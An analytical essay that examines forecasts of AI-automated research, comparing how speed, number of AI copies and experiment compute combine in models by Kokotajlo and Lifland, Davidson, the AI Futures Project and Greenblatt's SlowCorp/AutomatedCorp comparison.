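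Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much compute went to research, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by construction, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Even the 2024 figure is in doubt, because Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, with experiments taking the other 90%.

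The disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, better algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same chips, as Forethought points out, and compute is no longer a fixed input. Davidson also argues that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible large experiments has fallen over ten years without slowing progress. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because research staff grew quickly over the same years and could have made up for part of the loss.

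However, some improvements apparently help only in big models, and a fast researcher limited to small experiments could miss them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest.

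Whitfill and Wu wrote that 2026 paper with seven others. It describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive and gives no new value for *σ*. Companies could measure *σ* by randomly varying how much labour and compute teams get. This would be expensive, though using AI labour in place of human labour could reduce the cost. Alternatively, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

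Cunningham and colleagues avoid *σ* by asking how much research effort rises when a model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On their rough calibration, AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if each point added at least 15%. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, but that figure relies on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstates the gain. They think the gain per point is rising, but a shortage of experiment compute could lower it again.

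*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also models research inputs as complements, but its inputs are different research tasks. It leaves the role of experiment compute to future work, so its elasticity can't replace the missing one.

All of these calculations hold experiment compute fixed, but AI researchers need chips too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. AI 2027 sets aside 5% of the company's compute for AI researchers. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's power law, taking 5% away from experiments would slow progress by about 2%, and taking half would slow it by 24%. If a company speeds up its AI researchers by giving each one more chips, it therefore loses some of the gain because its experiments must be smaller or fewer.

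## How speed and the number of copies combine

In the takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman AI researchers are 30 times as fast as human ones and 30 times as numerous. One researcher who works 30 times as fast usually achieves more than 30 equally good researchers at normal speed, and a forecaster has to estimate how much more.

Thirty researchers can be slower than one researcher working at 30 times the speed, partly because some steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a project consists of 90 one-day tasks, 15 of which must be done in sequence. One researcher at normal speed finishes in 90 days. Thirty researchers need at least 15 days, so they are at most six times as fast. One researcher at 30 times the speed finishes in three days.

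Researchers also duplicate each other's work. If 30 people each pick one of 30 equally promising ideas without consulting each other, they will test only about 19 different ideas on average. A fast researcher who tries the ideas one after another doesn't repeat any, and can drop an idea when an earlier result makes it look worse.

Consulting each other reduces the duplication but takes time. If everyone spent a minute a day keeping up with each colleague, each member of a team of 30 would spend about half an hour a day on it. In a team of 481, it would fill an eight-hour day and leave no time for research.

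Thirty people know more between them than one fast researcher does, and they notice each other's mistakes. If their tasks are independent, they may also finish as soon as the fast researcher would.

### The parallelization penalty

A common way to combine speed and numbers is

labour = *s* × *N*^*λ*

where *s* is the speed of each researcher, *N* is the number of researchers and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 1, thirty researchers are worth one who is 30 times as fast. If it is 0.7, they are worth one who is 10.8 times as fast, and if it is 0.5, one who is 5.5 times as fast. Some forecasters call *λ* itself the parallelization penalty, which is confusing because a lower number means a heavier penalty.

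Speed has no exponent in this formula because a company where everything ran 30 times as fast, including the experiments, would do the same work in a thirtieth of the time. Real experiments wouldn't speed up like that, but a forecaster can account for this separately when converting labour into progress.

The exponent comes from growth economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which technology improves at the rate

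d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *A*^*φ* × *L*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and *λ* allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

Forecasters have adapted the equation in different ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies it to AI algorithms with experiment compute as the only research input. In that version, *λ* measures the returns to more chips, so its value is weak evidence about the returns to more researchers.

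Jones did not need a speed variable because human researchers all think at roughly the same speed. A forecaster who applies his equation to AI has to decide where to put speed. Multiplying speed by headcount and using the product as *L* subjects speed to the same diminishing returns as headcount. With 30 times as many researchers at 30 times the speed and a *λ* of 0.7, this gives 900^0.7, or 117 times the labour, whereas keeping speed outside the exponent gives 30 × 30^0.7, or 324 times.

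Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, built for his 2023 report, penalises speed in this way. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has separate production functions for hardware and software research, each of which combines labour, capital and computing power. Davidson raises the output of each function to a power, for which his best guess is 0.7, so the penalty applies to everything that goes into research. If AI instantly did half of each researcher's work, the same people would work twice as fast and have no new colleagues to coordinate with, but the model would count this as only 1.6 times the research input.

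The exponent has a moderate effect on Davidson's dates. With his other best guesses unchanged, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A value of 0.1 is extreme, because doubling all research inputs would then speed up progress by only 7%.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures research effort by the number of human researchers. This is reasonable for the past, when headcount changed but thinking speed didn't. For the same reason, the historical data can't show what the same number of researchers would achieve if they thought faster.

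### What AI 2027's estimates imply

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making every researcher 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 7, after allowing for the fixed supply of experiment compute. They estimate that having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by another 3. Since 7 is 30^0.57 and 3 is 30^0.32, a power law through their estimates is

progress multiple = *s*^0.57 × *N*^0.32.

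Dividing 0.32 by 0.57 gives a *λ* of 0.56. By these estimates, 30 researchers are equivalent to one who works 6.8 times as fast, and a company would need about 410 times as many researchers to match the gain from making its researchers 30 times as fast.

The figure of 3 is a brainstormed estimate with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a company short of experiment compute could do with more researchers. The researchers could watch experiments as they run, debate what the results imply and stop a run once the next one looks more valuable. They could put 30 times as much thought into designing each experiment, and more into interpreting it. They could also pursue work that needs few experiments that use a lot of compute, such as theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). *λ* would be 0.21 if the gain were only 1.5, and 0.92, which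 is almost no penalty, if it were 6.

The order of the estimates may also have affected the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland added the extra researchers to a company whose staff already worked 30 times as fast. Those staff would already have far more thinking time per experiment, which is most of what extra researchers provide. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had added the researchers first and the speed afterwards, they might have given more than 3 for the researchers and less than 7 for speed. The order makes no difference in a power law, but it can influence a person's guesses. The true exponents could therefore be closer together than 0.57 and 0.32.

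### The best split of a fixed number of chips

These exponents make it possible to calculate how a company should divide its chips between speed and copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not make this calculation, and neither does Dean. The calculation combines their estimates, so the errors in both affect the result.

Suppose that making each copy 1% faster reduces the number of copies the company can run by *e*%. The extra speed raises progress by 0.57%, and the lost copies lower it by 0.32% × *e*. More speed increases progress overall as long as *e* is below 0.57 / 0.32, or about 1.8.

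Under Steinhardt's rule, in which four times the speed leaves an eighth of the copies, *e* is always 1.5. Trading copies for speed then increases progress, at least until latency prevents further speedup, but quadrupling the speed would increase it by only 13%.

With the chips in the compute forecast for AI 2027, the number of copies lost for a given gain in speed depends on how the company gets the speed. If the time for exchanging data is negligible, spreading each instance of the model over twice as many chips doubles the speed and halves the number of copies, so *e* is 1. Serving fewer copies per instance loses more copies for the same gain, because the chips still have to read all the parameters for every token. *e* is about 1.5 at 440 copies per instance, 1.8 at about 260 and 21 at ten. The best choice is therefore to spread each instance over as many chips as the links between them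 allow, and to serve about 260 copies with it.

Dean expects the company to have about 4,000 of these chips for automated research in early 2027. At his slow extreme, they run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens per second, and at his fast extreme, they run 4,000 copies at 1,350. His published setting is 300,000 copies at 230. The table shows how much progress each setting yields relative to the published one, with the speed exponent held at 0.57 and *λ* varied. It also includes a setting of 120,000 copies at 576 tokens per second, which his bandwidth formula gives for instances of ten chips that each run 300 copies.

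| *λ* | Gain from 30 times the copies | 1.76 million at 45 | 300,000 at 230 | 120,000 at 576 | 4,000 at 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.5x | 0.49 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.8x | 0.53 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.6x | 0.65 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.56 | 3x | 0.70 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 3.9x | 0.80 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| 0.92 | 6x | 1.00 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.28 |

With a *λ* of 0.56, the two extremes are worth about the same, and the published setting is worth 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as either. The number of copies varies by a factor of 440 across that row, but a company that chose the worst setting would still get more than half the benefit of the best. The fast extreme is the riskiest choice in the table because it is the best setting if *λ* is 0.21 and by far the worst if *λ* is 0.92.

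The ranking of the settings depends only on *λ*. If progress depended less on labour than the exponent of 0.57 implies, the differences within each row would shrink, but the best setting would stay the same.

The ten-chip setting is better than the published one in every row, but only if exchanging data takes no time. A delay of 1.5 microseconds per multiplication, which is in Steinhardt's range, cuts its lead at a *λ* of 0.56 from 26% to 12%. With the 30 microseconds that Erdil reports for H100 machines, it is 19% worse than the published setting.

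Dean expects companies to shift slightly towards serial work in 2028, as extra copies add less and new hardware arrives. The calculation suggests that the shift would already be worthwhile in early 2027 if the links between chips are fast enough. A company that shifted could make faster progress but have too few agents to meet the takeoff forecast's definition of superhuman AI researchers. The definition requires 50,000 agents, and at four copies per agent, 120,000 copies make only 30,000.

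### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, calculates research output from coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. The model divides coding into many tasks and, for each one, adds human labour to AI labour. AI labour is the computing power the company assigns to the task multiplied by how efficiently AI does it. The model then combines the tasks using a constant-elasticity formula with a *ρ* of −2, so extra labour on one task makes up for little of a shortage on another.

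The model raises this total, *L*, to the power *λ*, which is 0.5 by default, and combines the result with experiment compute, *C*:

*X* = [*α* (*C*^0.65)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) (*L*^0.5)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*X* is experiment throughput, roughly how much useful experimentation the company does. The median estimate of *ρ* is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements. Research effort is *X* times research taste, and an equation like Jones's gives the resulting improvement in software.

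The project calls *L*^0.5 "serial coding labour", but the model has no separate input for serial speed. The term describes how much faster a team of fixed size would have to work to match the company's total coding labour. If AI makes that total 100 times as large, this becomes a tenfold speedup in the model, whether the labour comes from a few fast copies or many slow ones.

This makes a large difference for AI as fast as the superhuman coder. Thirty times as many coders at 30 times the speed provide 900 times the labour, which the model would convert to a 30-fold speedup. If speed were kept separate from the number of copies, the speedup would be 30 × 30^0.5, or 164-fold. The fixed supply of experiment compute shrinks this gap. If labour and compute had equal weights in the formula, experiment throughput would rise 4.4-fold with speed and copies combined and 7.8-fold with them separate.

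The difference is smaller when speed and numbers grow together. In Dean's table for 2027, the number of copies doubles during the year and each copy becomes 1.9 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, this would amount to 1.9 times the serial labour, compared with 2.6 times if speed had no penalty.

Other uncertainties in the model are larger. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. The project expects further coding automation to matter less and less as experiment compute runs short. The speed of takeoff then depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

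A model that merges speed with the number of copies still can't be used to work out whether a company should run fewer, faster copies. It also makes estimates of uplift easy to misread. The AI Futures Model estimates a parallel uplift of 1.8 at the start of 2026, meaning that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many workers would have. The corresponding serial uplift is the square root of 1.8, about 1.3. But the uplift of 2.83 that METR (2026) calculates for an eightfold rise in code is already a serial figure. A forecaster who mistook it for a parallel one would take its square root and conclude that AI makes researchers only 1.7 times as fast.

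METR's calculation also uses an exponent of 0.5, but that exponent is the share of time researchers spend coding and is unrelated to parallel work. The difference matters for forecast dates because a later version of the AI Futures Project's model uses uplift estimates to help work out how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

### Very large numbers of copies

A constant *λ* implies that enough researchers can finish any project arbitrarily fast. If *λ* is 0.5, a team of 2.8 billion could do in ten minutes what takes one researcher a year. This is implausible for any project whose steps depend on each other, so the penalty for working in parallel probably grows with the workforce.

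Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, allow for this by using two exponents. They assume 0.7 for the fivefold growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for the 50-fold growth from 4,000 to 200,000, so each increase is worth about as much as tripling everyone's speed. Greenblatt, the main author, chose the exponents, rather than measuring them, to make a comparison between imaginary companies fair, and describes the adjustment as fairly aggressive.

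| Forecast | *λ* | Workforce it applies to | 30 times the workers are worth | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.7 | Any size | 10.8x the speed | Best guess, applied to all research inputs |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 0.56 | 30 times the human staff | 6.8x | Implied by a survey-based estimate for speed and a brainstormed one for numbers |
| AI Futures Project | 0.5 | Any size | 5.5x | Default setting, applied to speed as well as numbers |
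| Greenblatt and Lifland | 0.7, then 0.3 | Up to 4,000, then up to 200,000 | 10.8x, then 2.8x | Chosen for a thought experiment |

Most of the workforces in AI 2027 fall in the range where Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.3. At that value, 4,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second would be worth 1.3 times as much as 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second.

Greenblatt's speed figure also measures something different from the scenario's figure for Agent-4's thinking, although both are 50. Greenblatt's 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock and a gain from better coordination, including sharing work with weaker models. A forecaster who used his figure and then raised *λ* because AI copies coordinate well would count some of the same advantage twice.

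In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) objects to the constant exponent itself. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work and combine the results. Examples of this technology would include an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's agent teams, which let several AI agents coordinate on a project.

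In Trammell's account, a company can raise the limit on how many researchers it can usefully employ, but doing so itself takes research. If parallelization technology improves as fast as research inputs grow, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

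Running copies faster avoids only part of this limit. A faster copy finishes a chain of reasoning sooner, without adding more copies to coordinate. But experiments also have serial steps, and Trammell expects that only better technology, such as faster chips, will shorten them.

### Shared knowledge and shared blind spots

All these exponents are based on intuitions about human organisations, and AI copies differ from human colleagues in ways that could make the penalty smaller or larger. The AI Futures Model uses the same exponent for people and AI, although one of its developers has agreed that separate exponents would be better.

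The main reason to expect a lighter penalty is that copies can share what they know. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same parameters and context as an existing one, and can read its code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together when AIs replace humans.

Sharing knowledge slows the copies down, though, because everything a copy reads adds to its context. If each copy received a 200-word note from 300 others, the notes would add about 80,000 tokens to the 20,000 that Dean assumes, and each copy would run at less than a third of its speed. A company would do better to have a few copies summarise the notes, but some information would be lost.

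The main reason to expect a heavier penalty is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Statistics gives a simple formula for how much this matters when many copies judge the same question, such as which experiment to run. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, averaging *N* judgements is as good as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, thirty copies are worth fewer than eight independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. Copies that work on different questions don't face this particular limit, but they can still share a wrong assumption about which questions matter.

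Trammell considers the lack of variety a severe limitation for now. He writes that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. But he thinks companies can eventually fix this, because a neural network is easier to change than a brain. With further training, a team of AI copies could become more varied than a human team of the same size.

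Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the loss of variety multiplies the pace of research by 0.28 to 0.95, though their table gives the lower end as 0.25. The middle of either range is about a half. Their other estimates (7 for speed, 3 for numbers and 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher) multiply to 52.5, and the loss of variety reduces this to about 26. Greenblatt and Lifland leave out this reduction by assuming that AI companies have overcome the problem.

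Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the loss once, to the whole workforce, so it doesn't affect the best split between speed and copies. If shared blind spots instead make each extra copy add less, *λ* is lower. If the whole loss fell on the extra copies, thirty times as many copies would be worth a factor of about 1.5 instead of 3, and *λ* would be 0.21. Running only 4,000 very fast copies would then be better than Dean's published setting.

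There is little evidence from real teams of AI agents, and Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied the question. Even the 11-day port of Bun by about 50 AI workflows can't be used to calculate *λ*, because there is no run by a single workflow to compare it with. *λ* was 1 if one workflow would have needed 550 days, which would mean that nothing was lost by working in parallel, and 0.5 if it would have needed 78 days. A value measured on the port would probably be too high for research, which is harder to divide.

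Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. A larger group may make less progress per agent because its members repeat each other's work, or because it has already found the easy improvements and only harder ones remain. The experiment would have to separate these two effects, which look alike in the results.

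## Expert estimates, the slow-company comparison and measured speed-ups

A forecaster can ask AI researchers how much faster their field would move if AI did all the work, instead of separately estimating the effects of AI speed, the number of AIs and scarce chips. The researchers' answers can reflect bottlenecks that a formula leaves out, but they have to imagine a company that doesn't exist.

### Interviews about an automated company

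Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked each of them to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, as skilled as the original but 30 times as fast. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, and its supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

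The interviewers asked how long one of the researcher's own past projects would have taken under these conditions. They then asked how long the field would need for the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. Dividing the normal time by the imagined time gives these speedups:

| Interviewee | Past project | 3 years of progress, or the period named | 10 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
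| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2x to 2.5x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x (5 years) | No answer |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 20x (60 years) | No answer |
| 4 | 10x | 10x | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | No answer | 3x | 5x to 10x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use these interviews in AI 2027, give a range of 1.5x to 20x and a log-mean of about 5. The log-mean, or geometric mean, of five answers is the fifth root of their product, so one very large answer raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The table's third column has a log-mean of 5.0. Using the 10-year answers where they exist gives 4.9, although individual answers change a lot. The fourth interviewee's speedup falls from 10 to about 3 over the longer period, while the fifth's rises from at least 3 to at least 5.

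Most interviewees thought the running time of experiments would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't bring an enormous speedup. They disagreed about how much better AI could get at choosing experiments. One argued that many people are already good at this and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an automated company might gain a lot by running more of that kind.

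Five people are too few for a reliable average, and the interviewers found them through their professional networks. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. The interviewers also didn't ask about the speed and number of copies separately, so the answers don't show how much of the fivefold speedup comes from the copies being fast.

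### Multipliers of 24, 26 and 417

Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the interview result twice to get a progress multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher. They first double it, because the multiplier covers only software progress, while the interviewers asked about all AI progress, about half of which comes from more computing power. They then multiply by 2.5, because superhuman AI researchers would all match the company's best researcher, while the imagined copies were only as good as the employees they replaced. The result is 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

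The doubling is slightly too generous. If half of normal progress comes from chips and that half doesn't speed up, then

overall speedup = (1 + software speedup) / 2.

An overall speedup of 5 therefore requires software to improve 9 times as fast, not 10. For the most cautious answer, 1.5, the software speedup is 2 rather than 3. Converting each answer in the third column this way gives a log-mean of 8.4, which lowers the final figure from 24 to 21.

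The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight of Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the speed of a real company, with its mixture of people, is halfway between these two cases in multiplicative terms, so they take the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

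Their step-by-step estimate starts with the sevenfold gain from speed, then adjusts for numbers, skill and the loss of variety, and comes to 26. They were surprised that this was so close to the 24 from the interviews, and settled on 25.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Both use the same factor of 2.5 for skill, and only the step-by-step estimate includes a penalty, of roughly a half, for a workforce of near-identical copies. The imagined company in the interviews has copies of every employee, so its workforce stays varied until Kokotajlo and Lifland replace everyone with copies of the best researcher. If they had applied the same penalty at that point, the interview-based estimate would have been about 12.

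It is fairer to compare the estimates before these adjustments. For a company with 30 copies of each current employee, all working at 30 times the speed, the step-by-step method multiplies 7 for speed by 3 for numbers, which gives 21. The interviewees' answers for the same company imply 8 to 10. If speed and numbers contribute in the proportions that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, the interviewees' answers imply that 30-fold speed alone makes software progress about 4 times as fast, rather than 7.

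Kokotajlo and Lifland also extended the list of gains that they had made for the superhuman coder. They started from the coder's multiplier of 5 and added seven more factors:

- 1.5 to 3 for moving chips flexibly between projects
- 1.5 to 3 for debugging experiment designs and stopping runs early
- 1.5 to 3 for running smaller experiments
- 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments
- 2 to 8 for better research taste through more thinking
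- 1.5 to 5 for better research taste through higher-quality thinking
- 0.3 to 1 for blind spots that the copies share

The product is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900, and they rejected it because it "feels too high". The interval barely overlaps with the step-by-step estimate's interval of 8 to 139. Both intervals cover uncertainty about the individual factors, but not the possibility that multiplying them is a mistake. The coder's factor of 5 already includes flexible use of chips, smaller experiments and less waste, so the product may count some savings twice.

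Kokotajlo and Lifland found a similar problem in the interviews. The interviewees also estimated the gains from having no bugs, better experiment designs, smaller experiments and better use of resources. Multiplying these estimates gave a log-mean of 14, compared with 5 for the direct question.

The interviewees' individual figures suggest that one person accounts for much of that gap. Only three of them put a number on all four gains. The first interviewee's gains multiply to 1.9, close to that person's direct answers. The fifth's multiply to about 1.5, half the lowest direct answer. The third's multiply to at least 400, compared with a direct answer of 20. Most of these factors also describe how much faster experiments would finish, not how much faster the field would advance.

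Listing factors magnifies a person's general optimism or caution, because the same attitude affects several of the numbers being multiplied. It therefore doesn't always inflate the result. Asking for the overall multiplier directly avoids this magnification, though people may answer with whatever number sounds reasonable. Kokotajlo and Lifland seem right to prefer the lower figures, but the choice of method changes the multiplier 16-fold, and they chose partly by judging which results were plausible.

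### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

It may be easier to judge how much progress a company would lose with slower researchers than how much it would gain with faster ones. Greenblatt and Lifland base their slow-company comparison on this idea. They describe three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power, measured in H100-years (one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year). The last row of the table divides each company's number of chips by its number of researchers.

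| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
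| H100 chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp represents a future AI company with human staff, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after full automation. AutomatedCorp would have 10 million chips for one year, but its researchers would think 50 times as fast, so to them it would seem like having 200,000 chips for 50 years. Greenblatt expects that by then a model about as capable as GPT-4 will take roughly 15,000 H100-hours to train. If each company divided its chips equally among its researchers, a NormalCorp researcher could train such a model in six hours, while an AutomatedCorp researcher would need 1.7 years of subjective time.

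Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, so moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would make progress at least 10 times as fast. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same 50-fold gain in time, a larger gain in numbers and a broadly similar gain in quality. Greenblatt argues that it should therefore bring at least a similar speedup, and his best guess is about 20x. He asks anyone who expects SlowCorp to be crippled, but AutomatedCorp to gain little, to explain why the two moves should differ so much.

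### Testing the symmetry

Greenblatt made the two moves similar on purpose. With his exponents for parallel work, 0.7 for the first move and 0.3 for the second, the growth in staff has the same effect as roughly tripling speed in both. Multiplying by the 50-fold difference in time gives 154 times the labour for the first move and 162 times for the second, before any change in quality.

Equal changes in labour don't have to produce equal changes in progress, though. The table below uses the constant-elasticity formula to show how far the two differ. A lower *ρ* means labour is a worse substitute for compute.

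| Weight of compute | *ρ* | NormalCorp compared with SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 21x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12x | 13x |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 23x | 7x |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 37x | 4x |
| 0.12 | −0.6 | 126x | 21x |

When *ρ* is 0, the symmetry holds almost exactly. When it is −0.4 and the weights are equal, SlowCorp is 37 times as slow as NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only 4 times as fast. Every row is consistent with Greenblatt's claim that SlowCorp would be at least 10 times as slow, so a strong intuition about SlowCorp isn't enough to predict how fast AutomatedCorp would be.

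The last row uses the values that fit the informal Slack poll of AI safety researchers about having more or less compute. It gives a 21-fold speedup despite the very low *ρ*, because labour matters much more than compute at the starting point. So Greenblatt's 20x can be compatible with a large asymmetry if labour constrains today's companies much more than chips do.

Greenblatt illustrates this objection with a farm, which would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its water but gain little with a hundred times as much. A company that already balances its spending on chips and staff could be in the same position. He replies that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, so there is no narrow range of inputs in which research works well. He adds that companies have never been able to balance speed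 against compute, because they cannot hire people who think many times faster at any salary.

The point about salaries rightly shows that biology, rather than choice, sets the present speed of researchers, but it doesn't show that faster researchers would help much. The growth in compute is more disputed. In the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's post, one reader objects that research may be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that this number didn't grow over that period. Greenblatt answers that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that this would set it back by slightly over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could regain if its research went fast enough. The reader agrees that this is a plausible strategy, but doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting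 on models as small as GPT-2.

Another reader argues that SlowCorp would do badly for a reason that doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. Companies have adapted their methods to the present ratio of researchers to chips, and SlowCorp's staff would suddenly have 625,000 chips each and no established way to use them. They couldn't even finish an ordinary large training run, which takes longer than a week. If AI research had developed with so few people and so many chips, SlowCorp would have shorter training runs and much more automation. AutomatedCorp also needs new methods, but it has 50 subjective years to develop them. This seems to be the best objection to the comparison, because it explains why SlowCorp seems so hopeless without implying anything about AutomatedCorp. The reader concludes that the comparison should use a SlowCorp that evolved under its own constraints, but can't guess how fast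 that company would be.

Start-up time is a similar concern, because people take days to get into a problem, so a week is worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. He also points out that 50 continuous years may be worth more than 50 separate years for the same reason, though he accepts that the difference between a week and a year is probably harder on people.

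A reader who pictured 500 million chips working for a week found the connections between the chips to be the main problem, since ten times as many chips usually can't finish a training run in a tenth of the time. Greenblatt had told readers to ignore this problem, and suggests imagining SlowCorp with 10 million chips that are each 50 times as fast. The reader agreed but still had the intuition.

Ignoring networking also favours AutomatedCorp. In the comparison, its researchers have 50 years and could wait five of them for a training run on 50,000 chips. The real company would have to finish the same run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips. If it can't spread the run over that many chips, its researchers wait longer than the comparison allows. Greenblatt says to ignore any such advantage for AutomatedCorp, but doing so leaves these waits out of the estimate, and they are one of the main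 reasons to doubt that faster thinking leads to faster progress.

The changes in quality are also not exactly symmetrical. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps researchers that good and raises everyone else to their level. If most breakthroughs come from a few exceptional researchers, SlowCorp's loss is bigger than AutomatedCorp's gain. Greenblatt could have made the changes symmetrical by making AutomatedCorp's best researchers better than any human, but he thought this would be harder to imagine. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 2.5 implies equal changes only because they assumed that a real company is halfway between the extremes.

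Greenblatt also makes a more general argument for symmetry, using imagined aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. These aliens might conclude from their own research that faster thinking wouldn't help them. They would be wrong, and Greenblatt argues that we have no better grounds for thinking that returns to speed run out at exactly the human level. This makes it hard to be confident that the ceiling on those returns is low. But evidence about how labour and compute combine in today's companies could still show that humans are closer to the ceiling than the aliens are. The existing evidence is poor, but getting better evidence isn't impossible.

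### How AutomatedCorp compares with AI 2027

AutomatedCorp's researchers are at most 17 times as fast as a person, excluding the factor of 3 for working around the clock. The superhuman AI researchers in AI 2027 are 30 times as fast, also excluding that factor. Including it, as Greenblatt does, would make them 90 times as fast.

However, Greenblatt and Lifland take the figure of 200,000 copies from AI 2027 and count each copy as a researcher, whereas the takeoff forecast counts them as 50,000 workers. This difference nearly cancels the difference in speed. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.3, 50,000 workers at 90 times the speed provide 192 times NormalCorp's labour, close to AutomatedCorp's 162 times.

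His 20x is therefore comparable to AI 2027's multiplier of 25, but it doesn't independently support it, because Lifland helped with both and the slow-company comparison uses the scenario's speed and number of copies. In the comments, one reader guesses 10x rather than 20x because large projects are hard to divide and manage. Greenblatt agrees that these losses might be severe, but notes that even if 50 times as many workers gave only a fivefold gain in speed, each worker would still be 50 times as fast.

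### A survey about threefold acceleration

In a pilot survey on rapid AI progress, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people to estimate the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Eight had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 were "superforecasters" with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much of it to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The threefold acceleration would happen if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

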